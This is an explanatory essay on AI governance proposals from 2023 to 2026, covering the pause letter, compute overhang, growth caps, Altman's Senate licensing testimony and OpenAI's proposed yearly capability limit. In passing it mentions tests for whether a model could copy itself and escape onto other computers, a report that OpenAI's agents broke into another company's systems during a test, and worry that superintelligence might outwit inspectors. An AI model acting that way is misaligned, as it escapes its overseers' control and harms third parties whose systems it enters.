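A factor of 2.2 is small compared with the usual step between models. By the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, and the largest models of 2024 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶, fifteen times as much. One slightly larger run would have recovered everything that the six-month pause held back. The overhang objection to the actual letter is therefore fairly weak, but the pause would also have caused little lasting delay.

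Better algorithms would add to the jump, because research on them could continue during the pause. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the first training run after a six-month pause could have nearly four times the effective compute of the last run before it.

The objection is stronger against long restrictions, but it depends on how much hardware companies would buy while they couldn't use it for larger runs. If chip performance doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, a company with a fixed budget gains only about 19% in six months. Considering chip improvement alone, a cap of 2x a year creates no overhang, because the permitted runs grow faster than the chips improve. The rest of the gap comes from higher spending. Companies would probably keep buying many chips to serve customers, and they could later switch them to training.

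Practical constraints would also limit the jump. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps 10x, checking the returns each time, and that large projects take longer and longer to prepare. A 25-fold jump on the day a two-year pause ended would be unlikely unless companies had kept building data centres throughout, though a 2-fold or 3-fold jump would be easy.

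Governments could also lift a ban gradually. Barnett accepted that this would work in theory, but he worried that something might end the ban suddenly, such as a war in which the United States wanted powerful AI quickly. He also thought people would keep extending a ban to avoid the jump in compute when it ended, which would make the eventual jump larger. He gave a million-fold increase as an example of a jump that companies can't currently make. At 5x growth a year, a complete pause would have to last between eight and nine years to build up a jump that large.

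### Gradual scaling as a middle course

Piper described a cycle in which developers would stop, test what they had, "make models slightly bigger, and then pause again", until they approached AI that could transform society. She published the piece on Planned Obsolescence, a blog she wrote with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She did not say how large the steps should be. She called this cycle an ideal because she thought a pause would matter most just before the first model able to replace humans entirely.

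*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post published by the end of March 2023, proposes a numerical limit for gradual scaling. The largest training runs would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is about 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested the figure, which matches the growth rate before AlexNet in 2012. The limit was meant to work like the 2°C climate target, giving people who favor different policies a common goal.

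The limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and reaches 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ in 2032. It would have delayed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until March 2029. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would not be allowed until about the middle of 2035.

The author also wanted to count algorithmic progress. If a major new method cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, a model trained with it would count as three times larger. The proposal would then cap effective compute, which is much stricter than capping raw compute at the same rate. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the cap allows 1.58x growth, developers would have to cut their raw compute almost in half every year. The author left the exact measure open, so it is unclear how much of that progress would count.

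Most of the disagreement in the comments was about where to set the limit:

- One commenter wanted it slightly above Moore's law, to avoid a permanent overhang. AI was moving from a small share of the world's computing to a large one, he argued, and the real choice was how quickly to let that happen. The proposed rate already meets his condition, since an 18-month doubling is faster than a two-year one.
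- Another wanted the starting point moved up to GPT-4, because otherwise every developer without such a model would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The author replied that a limit pegged to the day of the negotiations would reward anyone who delayed them.
- A third saw no reason for a fixed yearly increase and preferred a halt until researchers understood the models better. After all, climate targets don't include a permitted rise in temperature every decade.

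One commenter suggested limiting capability growth instead, by capping the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of standard tests. The author liked the idea and proposed keeping the limit on compute but adjusting it according to the basket, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The commenter soon noticed that developers could move into areas the tests didn't cover. OpenAI also moved from compute growth to capability growth in May.

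### The pause debate of September 2023

Six months after the letter, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users include many people worried about AI, held a debate on pausing. *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the contributions. Alexander's October summary on Astral Codex Ten reported that the organisers had found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. Most participants thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

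He sorted the other positions by when a restriction should start and end. Some people wanted a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, lasting as long as the leading developers could pause without losing their lead. A related paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, discussed how developers could stop together if one of them found dangerous abilities in a model. Others, including the policy researcher David Manheim, wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator to check the most advanced models, much as drug regulators check medicines. Another group wanted to stop frontier development entirely, and the last group opposed any pause.

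Nobody in Alexander's summary proposed a yearly cap on growth, though regulators who approved slightly larger models one at a time might have produced something similar.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against any pause. She expected careless researchers to move to countries that hadn't joined, and companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Progress in those countries, she argued, would set a deadline for ending the pause, making a gradual exit difficult. She also opposed a worldwide pause, because she feared that any government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Manheim replied that international agreements had limited nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals without leading to tyranny.

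Many of these objections also apply to a growth cap, which needs a definition of what it covers and a way to bring in other countries. But a cap would require less of those countries. A company limited to doubling its compute each year can still train a larger model every year, so it has less reason to leave.

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was unsure whether such partial pauses would be good. He worried that badly designed rules would rely on trust, so that cautious people would drop out of AI development while less cautious ones raced ahead.

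Replies to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, another forum post, also discussed whether to slow or pause. Supporters of a slowdown say that safety research may need more advanced models, and that nobody would know when it was safe to end a pause. One commenter answered that people who keep scaling don't know whether it is safe to continue either. If researchers did need better models, the commenter argued, developers could end the pause then and increase capability slowly. On this view, a growth cap would come after a pause.

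## Altman's Senate testimony and the licensing proposal, from May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Developers would have needed official permission to build them, which went further than anything in OpenAI's February post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. But a developer that kept passing the tests for a licence could have scaled up as fast as it liked. Altman did not mention a limit on the growth of compute or capability at the hearing, in his written testimony or in the answers he sent the senators in June. His written testimony cites the February post in a note, but only to support a promise that OpenAI would be more careful with more capable models. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published its idea of a yearly limit on the growth of capability.

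### What Altman asked for

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Several senators thought Congress had left social media alone for too long and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

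Altman gave his clearest answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, he listed three:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
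3. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would check whether each model met the standards.

In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was softer, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain capability. Registration only requires a company to tell the government what it is doing, without waiting for permission as it would for a licence. In his answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) backed registration, disclosure and licensing together, and pointed out that governments already license aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

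Altman did not want licences for the models then on the market. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover everything AI can do, from songs to election fakes, he replied that the scheme was for systems closer to AGI, and that he did not know how far off those were (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024, the official record of the hearing).

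The tests were the least developed part of the plan. Kennedy asked in writing for a list of tests that a model must pass before release, and Altman replied by describing how OpenAI made its own decisions. Sometimes it set a numerical threshold, such as the share of harmful requests a model had to refuse, and sometimes it relied on judgement, such as whether its understanding of a model's risks had stabilised. An auditor can check a company against a threshold only after someone has chosen one. Altman expected companies and policymakers to keep working out the standards.

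Altman also wanted international rules, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive graphics processors and American power over the companies that make them. Hwang and others had made this argument about compute since 2018. Altman used it to explain how a country could enforce licences abroad, and did not mention using it to control the pace of AI development.

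### Compute or capability as the dividing line

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to define what a law should cover. Altman said the easiest way was to require a licence above a set amount of compute, though he was not sure it was the best. He preferred to require a licence for models with certain capabilities and apply lighter rules to weaker models. He thought this rule would be harder to write but more accurate.

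Ossoff asked which capabilities should require a licence. Altman wanted to send a list later, but when Ossoff pressed him he named the ability to change people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. A licence requirement for persuasion might well have covered GPT-4, even though Altman had told Hirono that he did not mean to license current models.

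Altman added that a compute threshold would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a licensing threshold set at GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 would have had to fall to about 2.5 × 10²³ by 2026 to keep covering models as capable as GPT-4. A licence tied to a fixed capability would therefore cover more developers every year, including the small ones Altman wanted to leave alone. A growth cap that started at the same point and doubled each year would instead have risen to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 1,300 times the licensing threshold.

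OpenAI already used both measures internally. According to the June answers, a safety board gave extra review to models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, often because OpenAI had trained them with far more compute. Heim and Koessler later recommended a similar two-step check to regulators.

Nobody at the hearing suggested using a licensing agency to cap growth, though an agency could have done so by refusing to license any run more than, say, twice the size of the last one it approved. The senators wanted to know which models the government should check and hardly discussed how much bigger the next ones should be.

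### Altman's answer on a pause

Hawley asked the witnesses whether the pause letter was right. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and said it had no plans to start in the next six months. But he rejected the letter's approach, asking what everyone would do after a six-month pause and whether they would then stop for another six. He thought outside audits, safety standards to meet before training, and attempts to break the model mattered more than "a calendar clock pause".

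The letter called for developers to write shared safety rules during the pause. The standards Altman wanted did not exist yet either, but he did not propose that anyone wait for them. He said OpenAI had seen nothing that would make it too dangerous to train the next model.

Altman expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would need to stop. A company would decide for itself whether to pause, based on what it discovered about its own model.

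The senators did not favor a pause either. Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait and that a flat stop would be like sticking one's head in the sand. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said no organization existed to enforce a pause and added, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." The same objection applies to an agreement among companies to limit compute growth, which would also have needed someone to enforce it.

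### Marcus and Montgomery

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, had signed the pause letter. He told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally", and later told Booker that he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were. His main concern was large-scale release. He said companies could continue research and try a system on a million or ten million people, but would need outside review before releasing a product to a hundred million.

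He compared this review to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The developer would have to make a safety case, arguing with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and independent scientists would judge it. He also wanted a cabinet-level organisation that could monitor products after release and recall them, public money for research on trustworthy AI, and an international agency.

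Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply where AI could do the most damage, such as in elections. Companies would have to tell people when they were interacting with AI and, for high-risk uses, assess the effects in advance. She pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act as a model.

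| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Yes, with power to grant and withdraw licences | Yes, at cabinet level, with power to recall products | Preferred existing regulators, but told Booker she could imagine one |
| What triggers the rules | A model's capabilities, or compute as an easier substitute | Release to a very large number of people | The use of AI in a risky setting |
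| Licences | For future, more capable models | Yes, after a safety case | Potentially, for some tools |
| Six-month pause | No | Pause large releases, not research | Doubted it was practical |

Hirono doubted that rules about uses would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery's approach also barely addresses compute or the pace of development, since it applies only when a finished system reaches people. Marcus's approach also applies only at that stage, although a long review before each big release might make companies less eager to train the next model.

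### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law in early September 2023. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, listed the outline's five parts as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal responsibility for harms, national security and competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

The senators' licensing proposal was broader than Altman's. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes its wording, which covers "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. Altman had wanted to license models that did not exist yet, but GPT-4 had been on sale for six months. By covering high-risk uses, the proposal also included some of Montgomery's approach.

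The oversight body could audit companies, according to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. At the hearing, Hawley had asked why Congress did not just let people sue, his preferred remedy. The framework would have let individuals sue AI companies for invading their privacy, violating their civil rights or causing other harms. It would also have made clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, did not cover AI. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), adds that the senators wanted export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from adversary nations.

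None of these parts limited the size of training runs or how quickly they could grow. Blumenthal called the framework the first tough, comprehensive plan for enforceable AI protections, and told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The Senate Judiciary Committee held another hearing, on legislation, on 12 September, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was among the witnesses.

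The framework did not become law. A year later, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part. It defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Where the framework had proposed licences and named GPT-4 as an example, the bill would require testing and use a compute threshold, the option Altman had called easiest.

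### The case against licensing

Most of the objections to licensing came up at the hearing itself, some of them from Altman.

Hawley raised the risk of regulatory capture, saying that for a hundred years, the industries that federal agencies were supposed to regulate had usually ended up controlling them. Marcus worried about a regime that looked strict but achieved little, with so much paperwork that only large companies could comply. Altman agreed that this was a danger and said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend people, which showed how close the companies and their regulator might become.

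Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, said the companies would run circles around an agency that lacked enough money and scientists. A shortage of scientists also makes capture more likely, because an agency without its own experts has to rely on the industry's.

Booker worried that a few companies would control AI, as a few already controlled much of the internet. Altman thought only a small number could afford to build frontier models, regardless of the law. He saw some benefit in this because the government would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus saw a risk of an oligarchy whose products quietly shape what people believe. Licences could have made it harder for new companies to enter the market, though they would not have caused the concentration.

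A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone run a copy. Those copies would remain if the agency later withdrew the licence, and the developer could not meet any condition that required it to monitor users. Altman wanted to protect open models by keeping them below the licensing threshold, which works as long as they are much weaker than the frontier. Once an open model crosses the threshold, the government has to forbid its publication or accept that a licence gives it little control over the model.

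Altman admitted in June that nobody had settled how to define the models that would need a licence. CSET made the same point about the senators' framework. Vague wording would hurt small companies most, because they can least afford lawyers to work out whether it covers them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, opposed licensing altogether in their June 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that because training keeps getting cheaper, a government would need increasingly intrusive policing to stop unlicensed models. They also thought that relying on a few approved models would be dangerous, because a flaw in one would spread to every product built on it.

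The usual reply to the first point is that licences only have to cover the frontier. Very large training runs need many thousands of chips, and Shavit's plan showed how inspectors might find them. Models trained with less compute would later match the licensed one, but by then people would have had time to study it and prepare. How much time they would have depends on how quickly the compute needed to match a given model falls. If it falls 3x a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to match today's best model. At MIRI's figure of 60x, the same developer would need just over one year. Licensing is therefore a reasonable way to gain time at the slower rate but a poor one at the faster rate.

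The second point is harder to answer, because a licensing agency could require better testing of each model but could not easily make companies build different ones.

Montgomery feared that setting up a new agency would distract from harms that existing regulators could already tackle. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, answered that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hawley suggested lawsuits as an alternative, but Marcus pointed out that a case can take ten years or more, and that it was unclear how existing law treated large amounts of machine-made misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of a very large lawsuit would change a company's behaviour long before a verdict.

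A growth cap would avoid some of these objections. Regulators would not have to judge whether a particular model is safe, so companies would have less to lobby over, and the cap would not affect most small developers. But if each company's limit depended on its own previous run, the cap would favour incumbents in another way, because the companies already ahead could keep the largest allowances.

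### OpenAI's later positions

In May 2025 Altman testified before senators again, alongside executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and the questions were about winning a global race. Asked how requiring government approval before a model's release would affect the American position, he said it would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025).

This is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 proposal to license systems more capable than GPT-4, since such systems were on the market by 2025. He had already raised the worry behind his new answer in 2023, when Senator Peter Welch asked what might go wrong with an agency. The first danger Altman named was that it would slow American industry and let China or someone else get ahead. Two years later, he gave this danger much more weight than the reasons for having an agency.

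OpenAI changed its position again in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. By then its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and the Trump administration was still largely resisting binding rules.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was sceptical of AI companies' warnings. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Independent audits were the third item on the list Altman gave Kennedy in 2023, so OpenAI was resisting in the states a requirement its chief executive had asked Congress to impose.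 It could do so consistently if it wanted one national rule instead of a different one in every state.

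## OpenAI's proposal of a yearly rate and the first responses, May to December 2023

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI proposed a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post of about 800 words by Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The limit took up half a sentence and was one of two examples of how leading developers might coordinate. Most people who responded cared more about the post's proposal for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. No government or rival company seems to have taken up the yearly limit in 2023, and OpenAI did little to pursue it.

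### Two ways to coordinate

The post is about superintelligence, which OpenAI defined as AI dramatically more capable than AGI. OpenAI thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It wanted the leading developers to coordinate to keep the technology safe and help society absorb it smoothly.

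One way to do this was for major governments to set up a project that many existing efforts would join. The other was for developers, backed by a new organisation, to "collectively agree" to limit the growth of capability at the frontier to "a certain rate per year".

A joint project would reduce racing by merging the competitors, but it could move as fast as its members liked. A yearly limit would keep the companies separate and stop any of them from jumping far beyond the current frontier. OpenAI presented these as two of many options and did not say which it preferred. The effect of a limit would have depended heavily on the rate. If the limit had halved the growth of capability from the start, developments that OpenAI thought conceivable within ten years would have taken about twenty.

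OpenAI wanted the new organisation to be "something like an IAEA". Developers above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. The agency could also restrict how widely they deployed a system and set security requirements. Companies could first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then require it. OpenAI wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

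OpenAI's list of powers for the agency did not include stopping a training run or measuring how much capability had grown, though it ended with "etc." An agency with only the listed powers could keep a model off the market, but the developer could still use it internally. The yearly limit also depended on the agency's backing, and OpenAI expected to need the agency only "eventually".

OpenAI proposed that companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" would need no licences or audits. It thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. Quartz pointed out that it was unclear which models would qualify for the exemption. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, suggested a threshold of about 10²⁴ operations, which would exempt GPT-3 but cover GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

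### From compute to capability

In February, OpenAI had suggested limiting the growth of compute. By May it was suggesting a limit on the growth of capability instead, without explaining the change. A limit on capability would also cover gains from algorithms and post-training, which a compute cap does not.

Capability is much harder to measure, however. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in about the bottom tenth. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. A regulator's estimate of progress would therefore have depended heavily on which test it used.

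A company could also train a model in good faith and then find that it had gone over the limit, because nobody can test a model before training it. The agreement would have to specify whether the company should wait a year, release a weaker version or delete the model. Testing at intervals during training would catch some of these cases earlier.

OpenAI also thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the agency workable. But such tracking could verify compliance with a limit on compute growth but not with a limit on capability. Readers also confused the two limits. One critic on the forum LessWrong described the proposal as an international agency limiting "compute growth", although OpenAI had changed the word to capability.

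### What the post left open

| Detail | What OpenAI gave | What a working agreement would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | "A certain rate per year" | A number, and a rule on whether a company can save unused growth for later |
| Unit | "AI capability" | An agreed set of tests, and someone to replace them when they become too easy |
| Baseline | Nothing | A named model or score from which to count |
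| Parties | "The leading development efforts" | A list of companies and countries, with terms for newcomers |
| Penalties | The "backing power" of a new organisation | A stated consequence for going over the limit |
| Start | Nothing | A date, or an event that brings the limit into force |

OpenAI called the post its "initial thinking", and an 800-word post could not be expected to set out a detailed agreement. But *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, published two months earlier, had already given a rate, a unit and a starting point for a limit on compute. It put growth at the time at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so its target would have spread ten years of growth at that rate over twenty-five. OpenAI could have named a figure for discussion, although companies that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

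The missing start date mattered most for OpenAI's own behaviour, because the company could support a limit indefinitely without ever being bound by it. In 2026 OpenAI suggested conditions instead of a rate, asking governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop".

### Why OpenAI did not propose stopping

OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the danger. It expected the technology to lead to a much better world, with gains in education, creative work and living standards. It also thought stopping development would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits are so large, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and more groups are working on it. OpenAI said that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

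In *AI #13*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2023) thought OpenAI should have given a third reason, some grounds for believing that it could handle the risks. He also held OpenAI largely responsible for how hard it had become to stop. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, mocked OpenAI for calling the technology an unstoppable outside force while building it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that OpenAI had undermined the agency it had proposed, since falling costs would also give the agency a growing number of people to monitor. The usual answer, as with licensing, is that the agency would only have to monitor frontier AI development.

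That answer is weaker for a strict limit on capability. Suppose the limit lets capability rise each year only as much as doubling effective compute would raise it, while algorithms improve 3x a year. Developers would need a third less raw compute each year to reach the limit. After five years, a frontier run would need about an eighth as many chips, so many more companies could afford one and inspectors would have more runs to find. A cap that let raw compute double every year would keep the largest permitted runs expensive but would allow capability to grow faster.

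### The comparison with the IAEA

The IAEA mainly checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It does not limit how many power stations a country can build or how quickly. If inspectors find a violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. The agency OpenAI proposed would have needed stronger powers, because it would have restricted ordinary uses of AI.

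Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. North Korea, the obvious example, expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But most countries that could probably build a bomb have not done so, and inspections help to reassure their neighbours. This mixed record doesn't rule out a similar agency for AI.

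The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a newsletter essay on OpenAI's post, raised a different objection, that nuclear weapons already existed when governments created the IAEA, while superintelligence was hypothetical and might be able to outwit its inspectors.

A closer precedent for a yearly limit is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It capped the number of centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium, the level of enrichment and the size of its stockpile. IAEA inspectors checked the limits, which were due to expire at different times. The agreement worked for a while, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, much as they could count chips, so the agreement is a better precedent for OpenAI's February idea than for its May one.

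In a LessWrong discussion, *"Governance of superintelligence" by OpenAI*, one commenter rejected the nuclear analogy itself. He argued that a second nuclear weapon can't cancel out the first, whereas many AI systems with different values could hold a dangerous one in check. He wanted a joint government project to keep distributing the technology, perhaps as open source. Another commenter replied that safe AI may cost more, take longer to build and be less capable than unsafe AI, in which case spreading the technology widely would let unsafe systems outcompete safe ones. Their disagreement is partly about how large these disadvantages are, which nobody knew in 2023.

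### How researchers and forum writers responded

Some news coverage left out the yearly limit. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, described the joint project and the agency but not the limit. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* mentioned cooperation among AI companies but not the limit. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* reported it as a limit on "the growth pace per year of AI", without saying that it applied to capability. Another news report, which Low (2023) reposted on his blog, quoted OpenAI's wording.

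Commenters on LessWrong mainly criticized OpenAI for leaving itself free to race. One called it "bonkers crazy" that the company still seemed to think it should make AI as smart as possible, as fast as possible.

Another commenter tried to make the strongest case for OpenAI's reasoning. If nobody built powerful models for five years, the commenter argued, the compute overhang might let someone reach AGI suddenly, with little public discussion. Language models might also be the easiest kind of AI to make safe, because they can be made to reason in text that people can read, and slowing them could let more dangerous designs overtake them. The commenter thought this argument was self-serving but fairly solid.

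The critic replied that OpenAI was adding to the overhang it feared, since its success had led chipmakers to design hardware for large language models. He said he would have believed the company more if it had put similar effort into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's defender then conceded that everyone would be safer if everyone slowed down. He thought one company stepping aside would achieve little, but regulation could slow the whole field. He said it would be possible to "slow and meter progress" without creating an overhang, but harder than solving alignment.

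That concession matters for the yearly limit because the limit would have bound every leading company at once. If all the serious competitors had joined, it would have removed the main excuse for racing, that somebody less careful would otherwise take the lead.

Soroush Pour, another participant, objected that the critics had ignored the yearly limit, one of the few times a leading AI company had publicly discussed slowing down. He thought OpenAI was trying to balance safety against staying near the front, and that the post set out ways to slow down without making the eventual outcome worse. A critic asked why OpenAI had not also offered to arrange a limit with other companies in the meantime, unless one of them was already training something more powerful than GPT-4. That promise would have been far more useful, since OpenAI could have made it without waiting for an agency and the exception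 would have protected it from being overtaken.

Some commenters thought OpenAI's investors would not have allowed a limit on yearly compute growth. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, but the cap was so high that it gave the company little freedom to slow down.

The Algorithmic Bridge argued that any plan that depended on collective agreement would fail, because not everyone believes superintelligence is a threat or even possible. It supported the idea of limiting growth at the frontier while leaving small projects alone, but noted that OpenAI had rejected the six-month pause. Brockman had used the overhang argument in a TED talk in April to defend releasing models gradually, and the essay asked whether the argument also counted against a slowdown. The argument does apply to a slowdown, but less strongly, because a slowdown creates an overhang more slowly than a pause.

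In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the same post, one reader thought that comparing future AI to a large corporation was a euphemism, since OpenAI's leaders privately expected something far bigger. An OpenAI employee who had given feedback on the draft replied that the post was one of many attempts to convey the stakes, and that comparing your own product to nuclear weapons did not play it down. The choice of comparison affects the case for a limit, because few people would accept slower growth to avoid the equivalent of one more large corporation.

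Mowshowitz thought the post was about as good as anyone could reasonably expect, except that it lacked detail and didn't address how hard the technical problems were. He called the framework an excellent place to start, but complained that nobody was turning it into legislation. His summary mentioned the agency, controls on new frontier models and the exemption for smaller ones, but left out the yearly rate. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch credited OpenAI's products with helping the public discuss AI risk in concrete terms, but he couldn't yet tell whether he would agree with the company's approach to superintelligence.

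In September, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a more detailed alternative. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would study the danger, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The scheme has a clear trigger and needs no measure of overall capability, so it avoids two of the biggest gaps in OpenAI's proposal. But it does not address rapid progress whose dangers the tests miss.

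### How other companies responded

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for regulation in the Financial Times on the day OpenAI published its post. According to Prakash, he wanted rules that balanced innovation against harm, and cooperation between the United States and Europe. He did not propose a limit on growth. Earlier that month, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had said he preferred an agreement among the "key players" to early government rules. This resembles OpenAI's idea of a collective agreement, but Schmidt wanted to prevent "a race to the bottom" and did not mention a rate of growth. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, was closer to supporting a pause. He said companies shouldn't scale up further until they understood whether they could control the technology.

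On 30 May, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The statement contained no policy proposals.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed even with that. In June he called fears of extinction "preposterous" (Kahn 2023). In October he told the Financial Times that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive" and that some companies wanted regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety". Gizmodo reported that he compared AI rules to regulating jet airlines before they were invented. In a post that Futurism covered, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying".

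LeCun was responding to calls for AI regulation in general, but he would presumably have opposed a yearly limit on capability, because it would directly regulate research and development. Meta also had a commercial interest, because it was releasing the weights of its Llama models, and licences or audits for powerful open models would have affected it more than companies that kept their models private. But a limit that applied only at the frontier might have helped Meta in 2023, because OpenAI was ahead and Meta could have used the time to catch up.

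The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared AI regulation to Prohibition in the United States, which was supported both by sincere campaigners and by bootleggers who profited from the ban. He likened chief executives seeking protection from competitors to the bootleggers. He thought that large companies and start-ups alike should be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could, which rules out any growth limit.

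The exemption for smaller models was evidence against the theory that OpenAI was seeking regulatory capture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who usually criticised OpenAI, said the policy was "straightforwardly not the move for regulatory capture", in a comment Mowshowitz quoted. A growth limit would also have constrained OpenAI more than most of its competitors. But it would have protected the leading company from a sudden advance by a rival, and companies can lobby to change a rule while officials are still drafting it. In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) again reported fears of regulatory capture, as the heads of the leading companies called for regulation.

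### How governments responded

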